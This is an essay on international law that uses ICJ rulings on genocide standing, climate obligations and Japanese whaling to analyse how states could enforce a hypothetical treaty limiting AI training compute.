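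Myanmar also argued that a state may bring claims only on behalf of its own nationals, a rule in Article 44 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The judges held that a state's right to bring claims for its nationals, known as diplomatic protection, is separate from the right of every party to a treaty to insist on compliance. They observed that the victims of genocide are often nationals of the state accused of it. A nationality rule would leave many of them with no state able to sue on their behalf.

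Myanmar's last argument concerned Bangladesh, which borders Rakhine and had taken in most of the refugees. Myanmar called Bangladesh "the most natural State" to bring the case and argued that the rights of less affected states depended on Bangladesh's. Bangladesh had excluded Article IX when it joined the Convention, and Myanmar said this barred both Bangladesh and The Gambia from suing, which would have left no state able to sue. The judges acknowledged the influx of refugees but held that it did not affect the right of all the other parties to sue, and they saw no need to discuss Bangladesh's reservation.

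This part of the ruling would matter if B's model did its first damage in a neighbouring State C. A could sue even if C had opted out of the Court's jurisdiction, or preferred to say nothing because it depended on B for chips or electricity. Myanmar reasonably worried that outsiders might override the most affected state's choice about how to protect its interests. For example, A's lawsuit could ruin a quiet settlement that C was close to reaching with B. A duty to notify all the parties some weeks before suing would give C time to object, without giving it a veto.

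Myanmar also predicted that disputes would proliferate. Other governments joined the existing case as interveners instead of starting their own. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom filed a joint declaration in November 2023, and the Maldives, Slovenia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Belgium and Ireland filed separately. The Court admitted all eleven. They could argue about what the Convention meant without claiming anything from Myanmar, and parties to an AI treaty who agreed with A could support it in the same way.

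### Xue's dissent and Kress's distinction

Judge Xue, who had also voted against admitting Belgium's claims in 2012, cast the only vote against The Gambia's standing. According to *ICJ admits genocide case against Myanmar*, a news report on the ruling, she wrote that the OIC had "tasked and appointed" The Gambia to sue and that The Gambia did not claim any link with the alleged acts. She still joined her colleagues in finding that The Gambia was the real claimant, but she objected to a state suing without a connection to the events. In 2012 at least three of the sixteen judges would have required more than membership of the treaty, and ten years later only one voted that way.

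Claus Kress, the judge ad hoc appointed by Myanmar, voted with the majority. In a declaration, he distinguished a treaty's central duties from its peripheral ones. In an AI treaty, a limit on training compute would plainly be central and the format of an annual report peripheral. The register of large data centres is harder to place, because it looks like paperwork but may be the only way to notice that a facility is missing. If the drafters want every party to be able to enforce the register, they should include it in the list of articles owed to all parties rather than leave the question to a court.

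### Proof from outside Myanmar

The 2022 ruling settled who could sue, but The Gambia still had to prove events that had taken place some years earlier in a region its lawyers could not investigate. It relied mainly on the work of two UN bodies. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights forum, had set up a fact-finding mission, which published reports in 2018 and 2019. The Council then created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar to collect evidence for criminal prosecutions. Myanmar rejected the mission's findings and objected to the Mechanism's creation, and neither body could work inside the country.

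The Mechanism could share material for purposes other than criminal trials, and in June 2020 the Human Rights Council called on it to cooperate with the Court. The Mechanism gave both sides nine analytical reports, 40 detailed witness statements, records of its meetings with two military defectors, and a sworn statement by its head, according to its *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. This was a small part of what it held. It released information only if the provider consented and it judged that doing so would put nobody at risk, and it removed identifying details where necessary.

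The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert at the hearings in January 2026, and Myanmar called one witness. The Gambia's eyewitnesses had lived in villages where the army operated, and the Court heard witnesses in closed session, according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*. Myanmar denied genocidal intent but not the killings. Its representative, Ko Ko Hlaing, called the UN mission's report "neither reliable nor objective". Its lead counsel, Christopher Staker, warned the judges not to assume that a campaign group's report supports the fact a lawyer cites it for, Courthouse News reported.

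The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, the same standard it had applied in earlier genocide cases. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in those earlier cases the standard was practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, a term the Court avoided because of its association with criminal trials. The judges added that the required certainty depends on the seriousness of the allegation. State A might therefore face a lower standard when it accuses B of exceeding a training limit, but it could not rely on this, because secretly breaking a security treaty is also a serious charge. It would help if the drafters wrote the standard into the treaty.

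The judges treated evidence from the two UN bodies differently. The fact-finding mission had required only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, a lower standard than the Court's, so the judges used those findings with some caution. But they considered its methods rigorous and, on the whole, thought it more credible than similar sources they had relied on in earlier cases. The Mechanism had worked to the criminal standard of proof, and they gave considerable weight to its witness statements and six of its reports. Milanovic finds none of this very novel. It is still useful to anyone designing an AI inspectorate, because it suggests that a court will give most weight to inspectors who work to a standard as strict as its own.

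The International Court of Justice dealt with Myanmar's non-co-operation in only four of the 54 paragraphs on proof in its final judgment (paragraphs 128 to 131), as one of the matters bearing on the weight of the evidence. The judges considered the burden and standard of proof separately, and the standard remained "fully conclusive". A claimant whose opponent refuses to co-operate should not expect the Court to ask for less proof, although the judges may take the opponent's conduct into account when they weigh the evidence. If the drafters of an AI treaty want refusal to have a fixed consequence, such as a presumption that the training run took place, they will have to write it into the treaty.

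### Nine votes to six on intent

Genocide differs from other mass killing in its intent to destroy a protected group in whole or in part. Governments seldom announce this intent, so claimants usually have to infer it from what the state's forces did. The Court accepts the inference only if no other is reasonable. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026), published before the judgment, argued that this test and the "fully conclusive" standard of proof made findings of genocide rare by design. When Bosnia sued Serbia, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide but not for committing it.

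*International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) summarises the four grounds on which the majority inferred genocidal intent. Myanmar had long discriminated against the Rohingya and spread hatred of them. Its forces attacked Rohingya villages but left neighbouring communities' areas untouched. They committed sexual violence and singled out children. Their operations were also systematic and very large. Myanmar said it had been fighting terrorists. The judges accepted that an armed group had carried out attacks, but found many features of Myanmar's operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

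The vote was nine to six. In a joint opinion, the six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had seriously violated human rights, but they thought that an intent to drive the Rohingya out or to punish them collectively could also reasonably explain the evidence. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, observes that the majority and the dissenters agreed on the test, including that a state may have other aims alongside genocide, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. He wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical of the majority. They think its approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and may not strengthen the Convention's protection.

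The dissenters' objection is serious because forced displacement is a common aim of campaigns like this one, and with six of fifteen votes behind it, future respondents could raise it again. It would have much less force against State A if the AI treaty defined a breach by what a party did, such as exceeding a set number of operations in a training run, because B's aims would then be irrelevant. If the treaty instead banned training "for the purpose of" building weapons, A would have to prove what B intended, and B could offer a commercial explanation for the same run.

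The Court divided less over two of the duties that accompany the ban on genocide. It held by eleven votes to four that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by fourteen to one that it had not passed the laws the Convention requires. The judges split nine to six again on the duty to prevent genocide, with the majority holding that Myanmar had breached it by doing nothing to restrain civilians who joined in the attacks. In Myanmar's favour, the Court found by fourteen to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, and it held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged.

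A missing law is easier to prove than an intention, because anyone can read the statute book. An AI treaty could require each party to outlaw unlicensed training, investigate credible reports of it and publish the results. A state that could not prove another party had allowed an unlicensed training run might still be able to prove that the other party never investigated the report.

### Reparation for the victims

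The Gambia asked for reparation for the victims as well as a declaration. Article 48(2)(b) of the Articles on State Responsibility allows a non-injured state to seek such reparation, but states had hardly ever done so. *Reparation for the Rohingya* (Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) cites the Netherlands' submissions in the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration as an arguable exception. Myanmar relied on this lack of practice, but the Court sided with The Gambia and, for the first time, ordered reparation for victims at the request of a non-injured state.

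Myanmar must allow the displaced Rohingya to return home safely and voluntarily, and it must reunite families and restore or replace lost property. Where that is not enough, it must compensate the Rohingya, and The Gambia receives none of the money. Myanmar has two years to report on the restitution it has made and the compensation it proposes, and the Court will settle the amount in a later phase. *Repairing a Genocide* (Moffett, 2026) describes the order as groundbreaking for survivors but difficult to turn into real redress.

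The court ordered Myanmar to stop its breach even though the operations of 2017 were long over. Myanmar had to end its continuing failure to give the Convention full effect in its own law. It must also investigate suspects and, if warranted, prosecute them. An order of this kind would also help if a training run had finished by the time A got to court. If B still had a duty to investigate the run or to legislate against the next one, the court could order it to do so.

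In considering guarantees that the breach would not happen again, the Court looked at the nature of the duty, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition. It usually presumes that a state will obey a judgment against it. Hofbauer and Janig note that the Court did not mention this presumption in its reasoning on Myanmar, and that it pointed to the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denial of any harm. The Court refused one request, to order citizenship for all Rohingya, because it found that this went beyond what was appropriate in the circumstances. Judge Leonardo Brant and Judge ad hoc Navanethem Pillay criticised that refusal in a joint declaration.

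State A would have more trouble identifying beneficiaries than The Gambia did. The Genocide Convention protects groups, whereas a training limit protects people everywhere, and a model that has not yet harmed anyone has no victims to compensate. The drafters could describe the beneficiaries as all the parties and their populations. It would be safer still to list what a court may order at any party's request, such as supervised deletion of the model or a period of outside monitoring at the data centre, because the citizenship ruling suggests that judges may hesitate to order far-reaching remedies that the treaty does not mention.

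### The 2020 order and Myanmar's reaction

The Court also found, according to the Mechanism, that Myanmar had violated the provisional measure requiring it to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation. Yet Myanmar had filed the compliance reports that the same order required. By the 2022 judgment it had submitted five, all on time, and The Gambia had commented on each. A state can therefore report punctually to a court while failing in the duty it is reporting on. An AI treaty that relied on each party's own compliance reports would have the same weakness, and evidence about a training run, such as logs of chip use, can be erased more quickly than the remains of a burnt village.

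Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). It cannot appeal, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explained before the ruling. The Court cannot enforce its judgments. If Myanmar ignores this one, The Gambia may turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, are both permanent members, so either could block enforcement of a judgment against itself.

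### Investigators and witnesses

The Gambia has a small foreign ministry, but it could prove its case because others had already collected the evidence. The UN mission had published its first report fourteen months before The Gambia applied to the Court, and the Human Rights Council had not needed Myanmar's consent to set up either body. Hundreds of thousands of refugees who had seen the attacks were in Bangladesh, where investigators could interview them, and satellite images showed what had happened to the villages.

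State A could count on very little evidence of that kind. A training run does not force anyone to flee the country, and the engineers who know about it work for the developer and may be bound to secrecy. Among the Mechanism's sources, the two military defectors are the closest parallel to these engineers. An AI treaty could require parties to protect employees who report a breach and to give them a way to reach investigators abroad. It could also require operators to keep records of large training runs from the day the treaty takes effect, so that preserving evidence does not depend on a court order issued after a dispute begins.

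Above all, the treaty would have to set up an investigative body in advance. If the parties wait until they suspect a particular state, that state and its allies will have a strong reason to oppose an investigation. A standing body could start work at a single party's request, even if no party ever sued. For its evidence to be useful in court, the body should record how it obtained each piece, work to the standard of proof a court would apply, and give its material to both sides, as the Mechanism did.

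## The 2025 climate opinion: which treaties give every party a claim

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied the reasoning of *Belgium v Senegal* to climate treaties. This made it harder for B's lawyers to argue that the case belongs to human rights law and has no bearing on data centres. They could base that argument on the fact that the Convention against Torture and the Genocide Convention protect people from atrocities, while a limit on training compute doesn't protect anyone's rights as directly.

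The UN General Assembly had asked the Court what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The Court replied with an advisory opinion, which has no claimant or respondent and binds no one. Nor does the opinion give any court jurisdiction, so a state that wants to sue over emissions must still show that the other state has consented to jurisdiction in some other way. But later judges often build on such opinions. The Court relied on its 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention when it let Belgium sue in 2012 and The Gambia in 2022.

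### What the judges said about the climate treaties

The Court relied on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement, whose preambles both call climate change "a common concern of humankind". It concluded that the treaties protect an essential interest of all states, and that the parties therefore owe their duties under them *erga omnes partes*. It also held that states owe the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders *erga omnes*, because every state has an interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Jackson and Paddeu (2026) observe in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* that the Court had never before identified such duties by their connection to a common good.

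A state outside an AI treaty would struggle to use the customary duty against B, because the Court was describing harm to the environment, and a stolen model that shuts down a hospital's computers does not cause that kind of harm.

The judges were less clear about which treaty duties they meant. In one paragraph they described every obligation under the two treaties as owed to all. In the next they wrote that "some provisions" of such treaties create duties of this kind, and that every party has a legal interest in the "main mitigation obligations" (the principal duties to limit emissions). Jackson and Paddeu cannot tell whether the second passage narrows the first or only illustrates it. If an AI treaty left the matter to a court, there would be the same doubt about every duty other than its training limit.

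On remedies, the Court closely followed Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility, including the rule that a non-injured state may claim reparation for others but not for itself. The International Law Commission had admitted in 2001 that the right to claim for others was partly new law, and Jackson and Paddeu list China and Cameroon among the governments that voiced concern about it. The Court adopted this right in 2025 without citing any state practice. Sixteen months later, it ordered reparation for the Rohingya at The Gambia's request, in a binding judgment rather than an advisory opinion.

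The judges did not say which states climate change has injured. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf criticised them for this, since low-lying islands and other vulnerable countries might have a stronger claim than a state that is merely a party to the treaties.

The judges confirmed that a state can break the law without causing harm, so State A could obtain a ruling against B before B's model had hurt anyone. A would win no compensation at that stage, because reparation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. The judges also held that states must regulate private emitters, so a claimant need not prove that a company acted for the government.

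That duty to regulate is one of due diligence, however, so B must take proper care but need not guarantee a result. If a company evaded a serious licensing system, B could reply that it had done what the law required. Drafters who want B to answer for the training run itself should write that B is responsible for any run on its territory, even if B took proper care to prevent it.

### Three grounds and three AI duties

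The Court has never set a single test for duties owed to every party. It always looks for a common interest in compliance. In *Barcelona Traction*, and again in its 2004 and 2024 opinions on the occupied Palestinian territory, it also pointed to the importance of the rights involved. In 2012 and 2022 it added the practical ground that often no state could sue if claimants needed a special interest. In the climate opinion it expressly relied only on the common interest. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that something like the practical ground lies behind this reasoning, because damage to a common good may not affect any one state in particular.

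Requiring only a common interest would exclude few treaties, since governments rarely sign one without some shared aim. Kress (2022) suggests in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* that the parties must share more than a wish to keep the treaty working, because even the parties to a treaty on embassies share that. The Commission has put the identification of duties *erga omnes* on its long-term programme, so a clearer test may be years away.

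A training limit should satisfy the Court on common interest if the treaty explains what interest the parties share. If B objected that a model in its own data centre is nothing like the atmosphere, A could reply that a power station also stands on one state's territory, and the climate treaties cover it because its emissions do not stay there. A's case is weaker on the science. The Court could draw on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel, whereas experts agree much less about how large a model must be before it endangers people abroad. If the preamble called the risk from frontier AI a common concern of humankind, judges could rely on the parties' own statement that they share it.

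The importance of the rights involved is a weak ground for letting every party enforce a training limit. People have a right to life, which a dangerous model might threaten, but nobody has a right to have a laboratory stay below a given number of operations. A training limit may not need this ground after the climate opinion. The practical ground is stronger, because no state has a special complaint when a model has harmed nobody.

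A duty to report incidents is harder to classify. Suppose each party must tell the others within days if thieves copy a frontier model or its developer loses control of it. Every party has an interest in the warning, which might save lives. If State B hides a theft and the thieves attack State C's hospitals, C can complain of its own injury. But until the thieves attack, no state has been harmed, and if a court required a special interest, no party could challenge B's silence.

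B would reply that reporting is paperwork and not equivalent to the "main mitigation obligations". A could draw two answers from the climate opinion. First, the judges listed failure to prepare or communicate a national climate plan among the possible wrongful acts, so a state can incur responsibility for breaching a procedural duty. Second, they thought each state's share of emissions could be worked out, and mentioned that states have to report their emissions. Incident reports and the register of data centres may similarly be needed to check compliance with the main duty. A court might well accept this argument for serious incidents but not for a late annual report.

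A duty to share benefits probably would not give every party a claim. Suppose richer parties promise poorer ones cheap access to models or a share of the revenue. Such a promise can be binding, because the Court found that parties to the Paris Agreement must co-operate in good faith, including by transferring technology and money. But if B withholds computing time that it promised to C, C has its own claim, and A's interest is slight. The argument for a collective claim is stronger if B owes its payments to a common fund, because then no single recipient can say that its money is missing. Poorer states may also have accepted the treaty's restrictions in return for access. If they want every party to be able to enforce the promise of access, they should insist that the treaty say so.

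### When one breach injures every party

State A may be able to claim as an injured state rather than a non-injured one. Under Article 42(b)(ii) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a breach injures all the other parties if it radically changes their position on further performance. The Commission's examples are disarmament treaties, treaties that create nuclear-free zones, and any other treaty in which each party's performance depends on everyone else's. Each party to a disarmament treaty gives up its weapons because the others do. If one secretly rearms, the rest lose their reason to stay disarmed, even if it never attacks them.

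The Commission also mentions the Antarctic Treaty, which bars new territorial claims. If a party claimed an unclaimed part of the continent, every other party could demand that it annul the claim, even if none had suffered measurable damage. Likewise, A could demand the deletion of a forbidden model without anyone having to quantify a loss.

A training limit fits this class better than it fits the torture model. A government that learns of a rival's secret training run has a strong reason to start its own, whereas learning of torture abroad gives it no new reason to torture its own prisoners. Rivalry between the parties weakens a claim based on shared values, but it is also why one party's breach injures the others.

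B could still resist, because the Commission wanted the provision to be narrow and not every breach of an interdependent treaty qualifies. If an engineer's miscalculation took B's run two per cent over the limit, B could plausibly say that nobody's position had radically changed. That would be harder to argue for a run ten times over the limit. B might also argue that a small party without large data centres was never going to train a frontier model and so has no restraint to reconsider. Nuclear-free zones suggest otherwise, because many of their members had no prospect of building a bomb.

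The other two AI duties do not belong in this class. If B fails to report a theft, A still has good reason to report its own. If B stops paying into a benefits fund, the remaining donors can keep paying. A state left without its promised share might be "specially affected" and so injured under a different part of Article 42, but the breach would not injure every party.

A should plead both routes, with Article 48 as the fallback. It would have to keep them carefully separate, because the argument that no one else could sue depends on the breach having injured no one, while a claim under Article 42(b)(ii) depends on it having injured every other party. Drafters could make this unnecessary by including a sentence such as "A training run above the limit radically changes the position of every other Party." Since that wording would also cover the two per cent error, they may want to add a margin.

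If B settled with its angriest rival, the other parties' claims should remain intact. Kress doubts that one specially affected state can ever give up a collective interest on everyone's behalf. He accepts that it is fair to ask whether a state could do so under the ban on the use of force, where the common interest arises through an attack on a particular victim. A secret training run has no such victim.

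### Suspension and countermeasures

Injury would give A stronger remedies, including one that could bring down the treaty.

| What A may do | If the breach injures every party | If A is a non-injured state |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that B stop and guarantee not to repeat the breach | Yes | Yes |
| Claim reparation | Yes, for itself | Only for injured states or beneficiaries |
| Suspend the treaty | Yes, for itself, after a material breach | Only with the unanimous agreement of the other parties |
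| Take countermeasures | Yes, within limits | Unsettled |

The right to suspend comes from Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties operate. The wording of Article 42(b)(ii) is modelled on this provision. If one party to an interdependent treaty commits a material breach, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself, in whole or in part. The suspension releases it from the suspended duties toward every party, not only B. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, such as a training limit but not the format of an annual return. Except in cases of special urgency, the suspending state must give at least three months' notice.

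A government may not suspend or terminate a treaty's ban on torture because another government has breached it. Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules this out for provisions that protect the human person in humanitarian treaties. That exception probably would not cover an AI training limit, so one party's breach could lawfully release all the others from it.

That prospect might deter B, since its rivals could then exceed the training limit too. But A would decide for itself, at least at first, whether B had broken the limit. If A were wrong, its suspension would be unlawful, yet several parties might be training large models before anyone established the facts. Drafters could reduce this danger by requiring the treaty's agency to find a breach before any party suspends, and by allowing parties to suspend only the training limit, so that inspections and incident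 reports stay in force. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, which is another reason to put the right to suspend and its conditions in the AI treaty itself.

As a countermeasure, an injured state may withhold only what it owes to the wrongdoer. A could stop delivering chips that it had promised B under a trade agreement, but it could not train a forbidden model in reply, because that would break its promise to C and every other party as well. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once B has stopped the breach and made reparation.

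Article 54 leaves open whether a non-injured state may take countermeasures, although the Commission had found some precedents. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda after Congress accused the Ugandan government of genocide. In 1982 members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed trade sanctions on Argentina after it took control of part of the Falkland Islands. Other governments avoided claiming such a right. The Netherlands, for example, said that circumstances had fundamentally changed when it suspended aid to Suriname in 1982. The Commission concluded that practice was sparse, came from only a few states, and showed no clearly recognised entitlement to take countermeasures.

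The Court has not since settled whether a non-injured state may take countermeasures. Kress stressed that the question did not arise in The Gambia's case, and in 2025 the judges did not include countermeasures in their list of what a non-injured state may claim. Longobardo begins his article with James Crawford's view that it is better to let states defend global values in court than to leave them only with other means, such as countermeasures. Access to a court matters for an AI treaty because economic pressure works best for states that already have power. A state that controls the supply of advanced chips can hurt B without a judge's help, but most parties could not.

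Drafters who don't want these general remedies to apply have to exclude them clearly. Some participants argued before the Court that the climate treaties had displaced the ordinary law of state responsibility. According to Jackson and Paddeu, the judges rejected this argument because nothing in the treaties showed that the parties had intended it. If an AI treaty created its own compliance procedure without excluding the general remedies, injured parties could probably still take countermeasures.

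### Judge Xue's warning

In her 2022 dissent in The Gambia's case, Xue warned that, on the Court's reasoning, judges could just as easily find a common interest in many treaties besides the Genocide Convention, including those on human rights, disarmament and the environment.

Her main concern was consent. She argued that a court cannot presume that the parties to a treaty gave one another a general right to sue unless the treaty expressly provides for it. She recalled that in 1948 India had feared a clause that would let "an unfriendly State" accuse another of genocide "on vague and unsubstantial allegations". She also rejected the Court's practical reason for granting The Gambia standing. Sixteen states had reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, so no party could use that article to sue them, and nobody had claimed that this damaged the common interest. She reasoned that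 the wish to avoid such a gap therefore could not justify standing.

She was right that the parties to a treaty have not necessarily agreed to a right just because it would be useful. But a state makes a reservation openly and only for itself, while a rule against claims by non-injured states would shield every party, including those that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction without conditions. Kress would reverse her presumption. Governments may write a treaty in the common interest and keep disputes about it out of court, but in his view the treaty has to show that they chose to do so.

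The extension that Xue feared has happened for the environment. She added a separate opinion to the Court's climate opinion, but Jackson and Paddeu found that only Yusuf and Judge Dire Tladi mentioned duties owed to all in their individual opinions. By their account, Yusuf wanted the Court to say more about injured states, and Tladi wrote about how these duties relate to peremptory norms, the rules that no treaty may depart from.

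For disarmament treaties, Article 42(b)(ii) largely meets Xue's demand for a legal interest that the applicant can claim for itself. A serious breach of such a treaty injures every party, so each has its own interest and does not need to rely on the group's. The same would be true of a serious breach of a training limit, so A might meet Xue's requirement too.

India's fear is still a good reason for caution, because the parties to an AI treaty would be rivals with a motive to harass one another. Xue also pointed out that the Court's judgments bind only the two sides, so if A sued B and lost, C could bring the same case again. The treaty could require A to disclose its main evidence to B before suing. It could also give the other parties a fixed period to join A's case, and bar later suits over the same training run unless new evidence emerged.

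## Whaling in the Antarctic: judging a technical exemption

Australia won a case under an environmental treaty without claiming any injury, eight years before Judge Xue warned that the Court's reasoning could spread to such treaties. It had sued Japan on 31 May 2010 over whaling in the Southern Ocean, around Antarctica. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) regulates an industry and exempts scientific research, which makes it a closer model for a limit on AI training than the conventions on torture and genocide. Japan said its hunt was research, and the judges had to decide whether the exemption covered it.

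### A claim in the collective interest

Part of the hunt took place in waters that Australia claims, but Australia did not rely on that claim. It accused Japan only of breaking the Convention, and its counsel told the Court that Australia was defending an interest shared by all the parties. *Reflections on Locus Standi in Response to a Breach of Obligations* (Tanaka, 2018) treats the case as an example of a state suing over a duty owed to every party. Japan never challenged Australia's standing, and the judgment does not discuss it.

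The case is a weak precedent on standing because nobody argued the point, so the judges did not have to rule on it. Skotnikov and Xue, who had denied in 2012 that a shared interest was enough to sue, both voted against Japan in 2014. State A could cite the case as an example of what governments do, but *Belgium v Senegal* would help it more.

Japan contested the Court's jurisdiction. The whaling convention has no clause referring disputes to the Court, so Australia relied on declarations that both states had made earlier. Each had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance over disputes with any state that had done the same. Australia's declaration excluded certain disputes connected with maritime boundaries, and Japan argued that this exclusion covered the case. The judges unanimously rejected that argument because Japan claims no waters off Antarctica, so the two states had no boundary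 to settle there.

### The moratorium and JARPA II

The Convention's detailed rules are in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority. An amendment does not bind a party that objects in time. In 1982 the Commission set the catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986. According to *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (Owada, 2014), it did so under pressure from the United States. This moratorium bound Japan from the end of the 1986–87 season, and Japan started a research programme called JARPA the following season.

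Article VIII of the Convention lets a government grant its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling that meets the terms of Article VIII is exempt from the moratorium, and the permit holder may sell the meat.

JARPA killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales, a fairly small species, in 18 years. JARPA II replaced it in November 2005 and had no end date. Its aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, study how whale stocks were changing and improve the management of minke whales. The ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) gives these figures:

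| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, 103 in 2012–13, about 3,600 in all |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of zero | None |

Japan blamed the shortfall in minke whales on a fire aboard its main ship and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The ship could not haul larger fin whales on board, and Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair.

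By the time of the judgment, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from JARPA II. Neither addressed the programme's aims, and one used data from seven whales and the other from two. Japan also cited three conference presentations and eight papers submitted to the Commission's Scientific Committee, but six of those eight were cruise reports.

### Reasonable for its stated aims

Australia asked the Court to adopt four criteria for scientific research, taken mainly from one of Australia's experts: defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review, and no harmful effect on whale stocks. The judges declined because the criteria reflected one expert's view of good research rather than an interpretation of the Convention, and they offered no definition of their own. They accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research and turned to whether the killing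 was "for purposes of" that research.

The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They did not ask whether the aims were worthwhile or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them. The motives of individual officials did not matter either, as long as the research aims alone could justify the scale of the killing. Japan could fund research by selling whale meat, but it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

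The dispute over sample sizes shows how this worked. Japan's researchers wanted to detect changes in the proportion of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If that proportion began at 90 per cent, they would need 663 whales a year to detect a fall of 1.5 per cent over six years, but only 87 a year to detect it over twelve years. To detect a fall of 1 per cent over six years, they would need 1,617 a year. Both sides accepted the formula behind these figures but disagreed about why Japan had chosen values that, for one measurement after another, led to a sample size of about 850 whales.

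The ICJ looked for Japan's reasons for the values it chose and found few, without deciding which values were scientifically better. Japan had used a six-year period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for the other two species, although it justified the large minke sample by the need to study all three together. By its own plan, Japan needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, yet it set the targets at 50 of each. Japan also produced no study of whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of methods such as biopsies and satellite tags.

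The low catches further damaged Japan's case. Japan said it could still get useful results from fewer whales if the research took longer or accepted less accuracy. This made it harder to explain why it had needed 850 a year. Japan never revised the programme's targets or aims.

The judges held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had therefore broken the moratorium and two related bans. They also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its plan to the Scientific Committee before issuing the first permit. State B could likewise follow every procedural step for an exemption under an AI treaty and still fail to qualify.

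### Questioning the experts

Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of its Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, a Norwegian professor who advised his government on marine mammals. The Court did not appoint an expert of its own. The experts submitted written statements about ten weeks before the hearings, and each side could respond in writing to the other's statements. In court, the side that had called an expert questioned him first, and then the other side cross-examined him. Several judges also asked questions.

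Walløe supported Japan on some important points. He thought the minke target was "of the right magnitude", though he did not give the judges his calculations, and said the programme had already produced valuable information. But he said that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, that funding seemed to have influenced the numbers, and that the plan for fin whales was "not very well conceived".

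These concessions let the judges criticise the design without choosing between rival scientists. Where the experts disagreed, as they did about the value of examining stomach contents, the judges treated the question as a matter of scientific opinion and did not decide it. The Court heard from none of the Japanese scientists who had designed JARPA II. An AI treaty could require a party that relies on a research exemption to make the people who planned the training run available for questioning, because an outside expert may not know why they chose its size.

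### Owada's objection

Owada argued that the Court should presume a government's good faith unless the claimant offered "conclusive and indisputable evidence" of bad faith. He thought the Convention left the design of research to the government that issued the permit, and the scientific assessment of that research to the Commission and the Scientific Committee. He said the Court could check that Japan had followed the required procedures and that its activities fitted the generally accepted notion of research, but was not qualified to go further.

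Owada traced the reasonableness test to a World Trade Organization dispute about hormones in beef. There, the judges of trade disputes could ask whether a government's risk assessment had coherent reasoning and respectable science behind it, but could not make their own assessment. Owada thought his colleagues had used the test to make their own assessment. Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, rejected the test itself as foreign to the Convention and would have measured Japan's conduct only against the Convention's rules and guidelines.

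Owada was right that judges are badly placed to decide how accurate a study of whale pregnancies should be. But the majority mostly compared Japan's decisions with Japan's own plan, which takes much less scientific knowledge. His alternative would also have left governments with little supervision. The Scientific Committee can only comment on permits, and it generally does not adopt a majority view when its members disagree. Sixty-three of its participants refused to join the review of JARPA II in 2005 because the Committee had not finished reviewing the previous programme.

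His criticism is stronger on the burden of proof. The majority expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the objective basis for them. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that this reversed the burden of proof without adequate reasons. The majority's approach was sensible, since Japan knew why it had chosen its numbers and Australia did not, but Article VIII does not mention it. The drafters of an AI treaty should state that a party relying on an exemption must prove that it qualifies.

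### Exemptions for safety research and national security

Suppose an AI treaty allows training above the limit "for purposes of safety research". State B trains a model with ten times the permitted compute and says it needs a model that large to study whether such models deceive their testers. Under the Court's approach, State A could ask why B needed ten times the limit and not twice, whether B had considered using existing models, and what B had learned. State A would not have to show that the research was a sham. If B's developer sold access to the model, the sales alone would not rule out the exemption, but B could not use the revenue to justify the extra size.

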